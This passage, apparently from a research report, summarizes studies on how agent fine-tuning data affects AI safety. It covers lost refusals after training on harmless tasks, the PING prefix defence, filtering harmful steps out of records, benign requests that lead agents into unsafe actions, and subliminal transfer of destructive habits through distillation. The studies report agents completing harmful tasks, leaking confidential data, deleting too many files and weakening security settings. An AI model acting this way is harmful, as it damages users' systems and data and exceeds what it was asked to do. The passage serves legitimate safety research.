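Meta's program shows how the rules for collecting data can create gaps in it. Meta let employees pause recording for sensitive tasks. If they used the pause that way, the logs would contain few examples of the work that most needs care, but could still include habits from routine work, such as dismissing security warnings.

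### How training on harmless tasks weakened refusals

Developers usually train a language model to refuse harmful requests before it becomes an agent. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training survives fine-tuning on harmless agent tasks. They fine-tuned three open models on web navigation. They also fine-tuned those models and two commercial ones on tasks completed by writing and running code. Both sets of training records came from earlier projects, and Hahm and colleagues describe them as harmless demonstrations without saying whether people or models produced them.

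They then gave the models harmless and harmful tasks. The harmful web tasks took place on seven simulated sites and included buying illegal goods, posting abuse and uploading illegal files. The harmful code tasks included deleting critical system files. The table gives results before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Training | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
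|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4-9B | Web | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Code | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Llama's success rate on harmless web tasks rose by 20 percentage points. Its completion rate on harmful tasks also rose, by 38 points, and its refusal rate on them fell by 24. Gemini's success rate on harmless tasks rose by 33 points, while its completion rate on harmful tasks rose by 28 and its refusal rate fell by 17.

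Llama refused fewer harmful tasks after training, and both models became better at using websites. The web test had 63 harmful tasks. If no task counted as both completed and refused, Llama's rates mean that it first completed 15, refused 20 and failed at the other 28. After training it completed 39 and refused 5. It completed 24 more tasks but had initially refused only 20, so some of the increase must come from tasks it had previously tried and failed. Qwen's completed harmful tasks rose from 9 to 36 even though its refusals also rose, from 2 to 8, because it had become better at using websites for harmful purposes as well as harmless ones.

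The loss of refusals in Llama and Gemini is a separate problem that resembles a missing option. A record of a completed task begins with an action, so a model that imitates many such records learns to begin with one too. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot". Afterward, it gave much higher probability to opening words that start the task. Drivers in Tesla's data made a full stop at about one stop sign in 200, whereas a collection of completed tasks may contain no refusals.

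The records may not be the only cause of the loss of refusals. The web agents' prompt included the advice "try your best not to reject user's demand", which could have made every version less likely to refuse. Hahm and colleagues compared models before and after training, so their results do not show whether adding some refusals to the records would have prevented the loss.

### Restoring refusals by changing the first words

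Because refusals begin so predictably, Hahm and colleagues tried starting every response from the fine-tuned Llama with "I can't". The model then refused all the harmful web tasks, but it also refused many harmless ones, and its success rate on harmless tasks fell from 22% to 10%.

Their method, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), searches for a better opening. A capable language model proposes five openings, and the researchers score each by adding the share of harmless tasks the agent completes to the share of harmful ones it refuses. The model then uses the best openings to propose five more. After 20 rounds, the method keeps the opening with the highest score.

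On average, PING raised refusals by 68 percentage points on web tasks and 45 points on code tasks, and lowered success on harmless tasks by only 1.8 points. It worked less well for some models. Llama, for example, still refused only 36% of the harmful code tasks, or 39% when a separate program also screened requests.

To find the reason, the researchers also trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to separate harmful instructions from harmless ones. In the fine-tuned agents, it still responded strongly to phrases such as "hacking tools". When they pushed Llama's activity in the direction the classifier had found, refusals of harmful web tasks rose from 0% to 96%. Fine-tuning had apparently left the model able to recognize harmful instructions but much less likely to refuse them. This explains how a few words could restore so many refusals without retraining.

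The exact numbers warrant some caution because the fine-tuned Llama's refusal rate on the harmful web tasks before the researchers intervened was 0% in the tests of openings but 8% in the main results.

### Why safety training survived in another experiment

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) did not find the same kind of loss, despite expecting to. The experiment used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model acts as the agent and another simulates the results of its actions. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without saying by how much.

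Before any extra training, the model Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. All the open models that Plaut tested similarly tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information, even though their developers had given them safety training. After extra safety training, Qwen asked the user to confirm the dose.

To get his training data, Plaut had 27 language models attempt every task, which gave 3,888 records, none of them made by people. Two of those models also scored every attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Plaut then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of attempts at the same task and makes the higher-scoring attempt more likely relative to the other. He trained four models first on safety and then on helpfulness, and measured

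persistence = (S₁ − S₀) / (S₂ − S₀),

where S₁ is the safety score after both stages, S₀ is the score after helpfulness training alone, and S₂ is the score after safety training alone. If safety training alone gave 2.5, helpfulness training alone gave 1.5 and the two in sequence gave 2.34, persistence would be 0.84. That was the actual average across the four models, so 84% of the safety gain survived. The figures for individual models ranged from 64% to slightly over 100%.

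Both studies use Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, so the choice of models does not explain the disagreement.

| | Hahm and colleagues | Plaut |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of safety | Refusing harmful requests | Mostly, handling legitimate requests without causing harm |
| Source of the safety training | The models' developers | Plaut, using tasks like those in the test |
| Later training | Imitating harmless demonstrations | Preferring the more helpful of two attempts |

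The later training is probably an important difference. Imitation makes a model more likely to do whatever the record shows at each step, so if every record shows an agent getting on with the task, every example trains the model to do the same. DPO learns from the contrast between two attempts, so if both check the patient's file first, the comparison does little to discourage checking. Plaut's records also included careful attempts by stronger models, and the helpfulness scores in those records were almost unrelated to the safety scores, so training on helpfulness did not consistently favor recklessness.

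The safety training also matched the test more closely in Plaut's study, where the models had learned caution on tasks with the same format and kinds of tools. In several cases, the models that Hahm and colleagues started with already refused few harmful requests, which suggests that their developers' safety training carried over poorly to agent tasks.

DPO penalizes moving away from the starting model, which in the second stage was the safety-trained one. Plaut doubts that this explains the result, because the first stage had the same penalty and still changed the models a great deal. He has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. When the order was reversed, safety training wiped out nearly all of the helpfulness gain, so the effect was not symmetrical.

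Plaut regards his work as a study of a different setting, not a contradiction of earlier findings. To find out which difference matters most, someone would have to give one copy of a safety-trained model demonstrations to imitate and another copy pairs to compare.

### Removing bad actions from the records

A developer who finds harmful actions in a set of records might delete them. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, tested this approach on records written by AI models. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced about 1,000 office and technical tasks in which the agent overcame an obstacle by harmful means, such as shutting down another program or using a resource without permission. In one task, an agent analyzing students' quiz answers slowed an unrelated printer-monitoring program to free up computing power.

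Gemini then removed the harmful steps to make a second set. For a third set, it wrote harmless records from the start. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on each set and ran each resulting model 1,000 times through a simulated workplace scenario, unrelated to the training tasks, in which it could leak confidential information.

| Training records | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
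| ToolACE, an existing public set of model-made records | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmful, with the bad steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful, unchanged | 24.9% |

Deleting the harmful steps made almost no difference. Writing harmless records from the start worked better, but leaks were still more than three times as common as in the original model. Dixit concludes that the instruction to write harmful records left traces throughout them, perhaps in the choice and order of actions, and that deleting individual steps does not remove those traces.

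The filter itself may be another reason. Gemini's instructions were to delete harmful actions and any step in which the agent checked its own permissions or whether a resource was available, but to leave the opening message, which listed every tool the agent had, unchanged. A filtered record could therefore show an agent that has a tool for checking permissions and never uses it. Dixit did not test a filter that removed the harmful steps and kept the checks, so the experiment cannot separate this effect from hidden traces of intent.

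The result comes from only one model and one wording of the scenario, and the records contained no reasoning between actions. None of the fine-tuned models did anything wrong in tests for deliberate scheming.

Filtering worked much better for Balaji and colleagues, who made their robots far safer by removing the damaging demonstrations. They removed whole recordings made by people, whereas Dixit edited records that a model had written with harmful intent from the first step. For a developer with enough data, discarding the whole record looks like the safer choice.

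### How OpenCUA compares with other agents

An agent can also do harm in response to a harmless request. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for ordinary requests that lead computer-using agents to take unsafe actions. One request was for a login account with limited access. The agent changed system-wide settings to allow password logins for everyone, which made the computer easier to attack.

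To find such requests automatically, a language model made small changes to harmless OSWorld tasks, an agent carried them out, and the model revised the wording based on the results. Other models rejected wording that was unrealistic or openly harmful. People then checked the successful cases, which left 117 requests that had misled either Claude 4.5 Haiku or Claude 4.5 Opus.

Jones and colleagues gave these requests to seven other agents, three times each, and counted how many led to unsafe behavior at least once.

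| Agent | Requests that led to unsafe behavior |
|---|---|
| EvoCUA-32B | 35.0% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 37.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 41.0% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 43.6% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 47.0% |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 48.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 53.8% |

The most interesting comparison here is between OpenCUA, which learned mainly from people's recordings, and EvoCUA, which *EvoCUA* (2026) describes as trained on synthetic experience. All three OpenCUA models behaved unsafely more often than either EvoCUA model. But the gap between the two models with 32 billion parameters is 10 requests out of 117, or about 1.3 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent, so it could easily be chance. The gap between OpenCUA-72B and EvoCUA-32B is about twice as large and harder to attribute to chance.

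Even a real gap between EvoCUA and OpenCUA would not show that human recordings caused it. EvoCUA is newer and more capable, completing 56.7% of OSWorld tasks compared with 45.0% for OpenCUA-72B, and the two projects trained their models differently. OpenCUA also falls in the same range as the two commercial agents. The study's percentages are much higher than an ordinary user would see, because the researchers chose requests that had already caused trouble.

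The kinds of failure are more informative than the ranking. Many of the requests that misled the Claude models left a limit unstated. For instance, an agent given a vague request to clean up files deleted too much. A careful person would look at what was in the folder or ask which files mattered. OpenCUA's recordings contain few examples of either, but other agents made similar mistakes, so the lack of human checks in the recordings can be at most part of the explanation.

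### Whether agents copy insecure work habits

People at work reuse passwords, share documents with everyone to save time and click through warnings. An agent trained on recordings of this behavior could learn it as the normal way to do the job. None of the recorded-task experiments described above tested this directly with human records.

The closest evidence comes from an agent that learned from another model. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) gave a "teacher" agent a preference for destructive actions, such as deleting a file instead of archiving it. The teacher carried out safe tasks that required no deletion. The researchers removed any record containing suspicious keywords and trained a "student" agent on the rest, but the student still acquired the preference for deletion. They repeated the experiment with typed commands,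 using a teacher whose first choice for changing file permissions was a particular command.

This shows that an unsafe work habit can pass from one agent to another through records in which it never appears. The same may not be true of human records, because a model's output could carry statistical traces of its preferences that human behavior lacks, or carries in a form that a student model cannot pick up. A habit plainly visible in the recordings would be easier to copy, as Balaji and colleagues found with robots that learned from damaging demonstrations.

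Their design would also suit office work. Researchers could record two groups of people doing the same file-sharing tasks, one that gives access only to those who need it and one that gives access to everyone. They could then train one agent on each group's recordings, with the same model and method, and count how often each agent shares a confidential file too widely.
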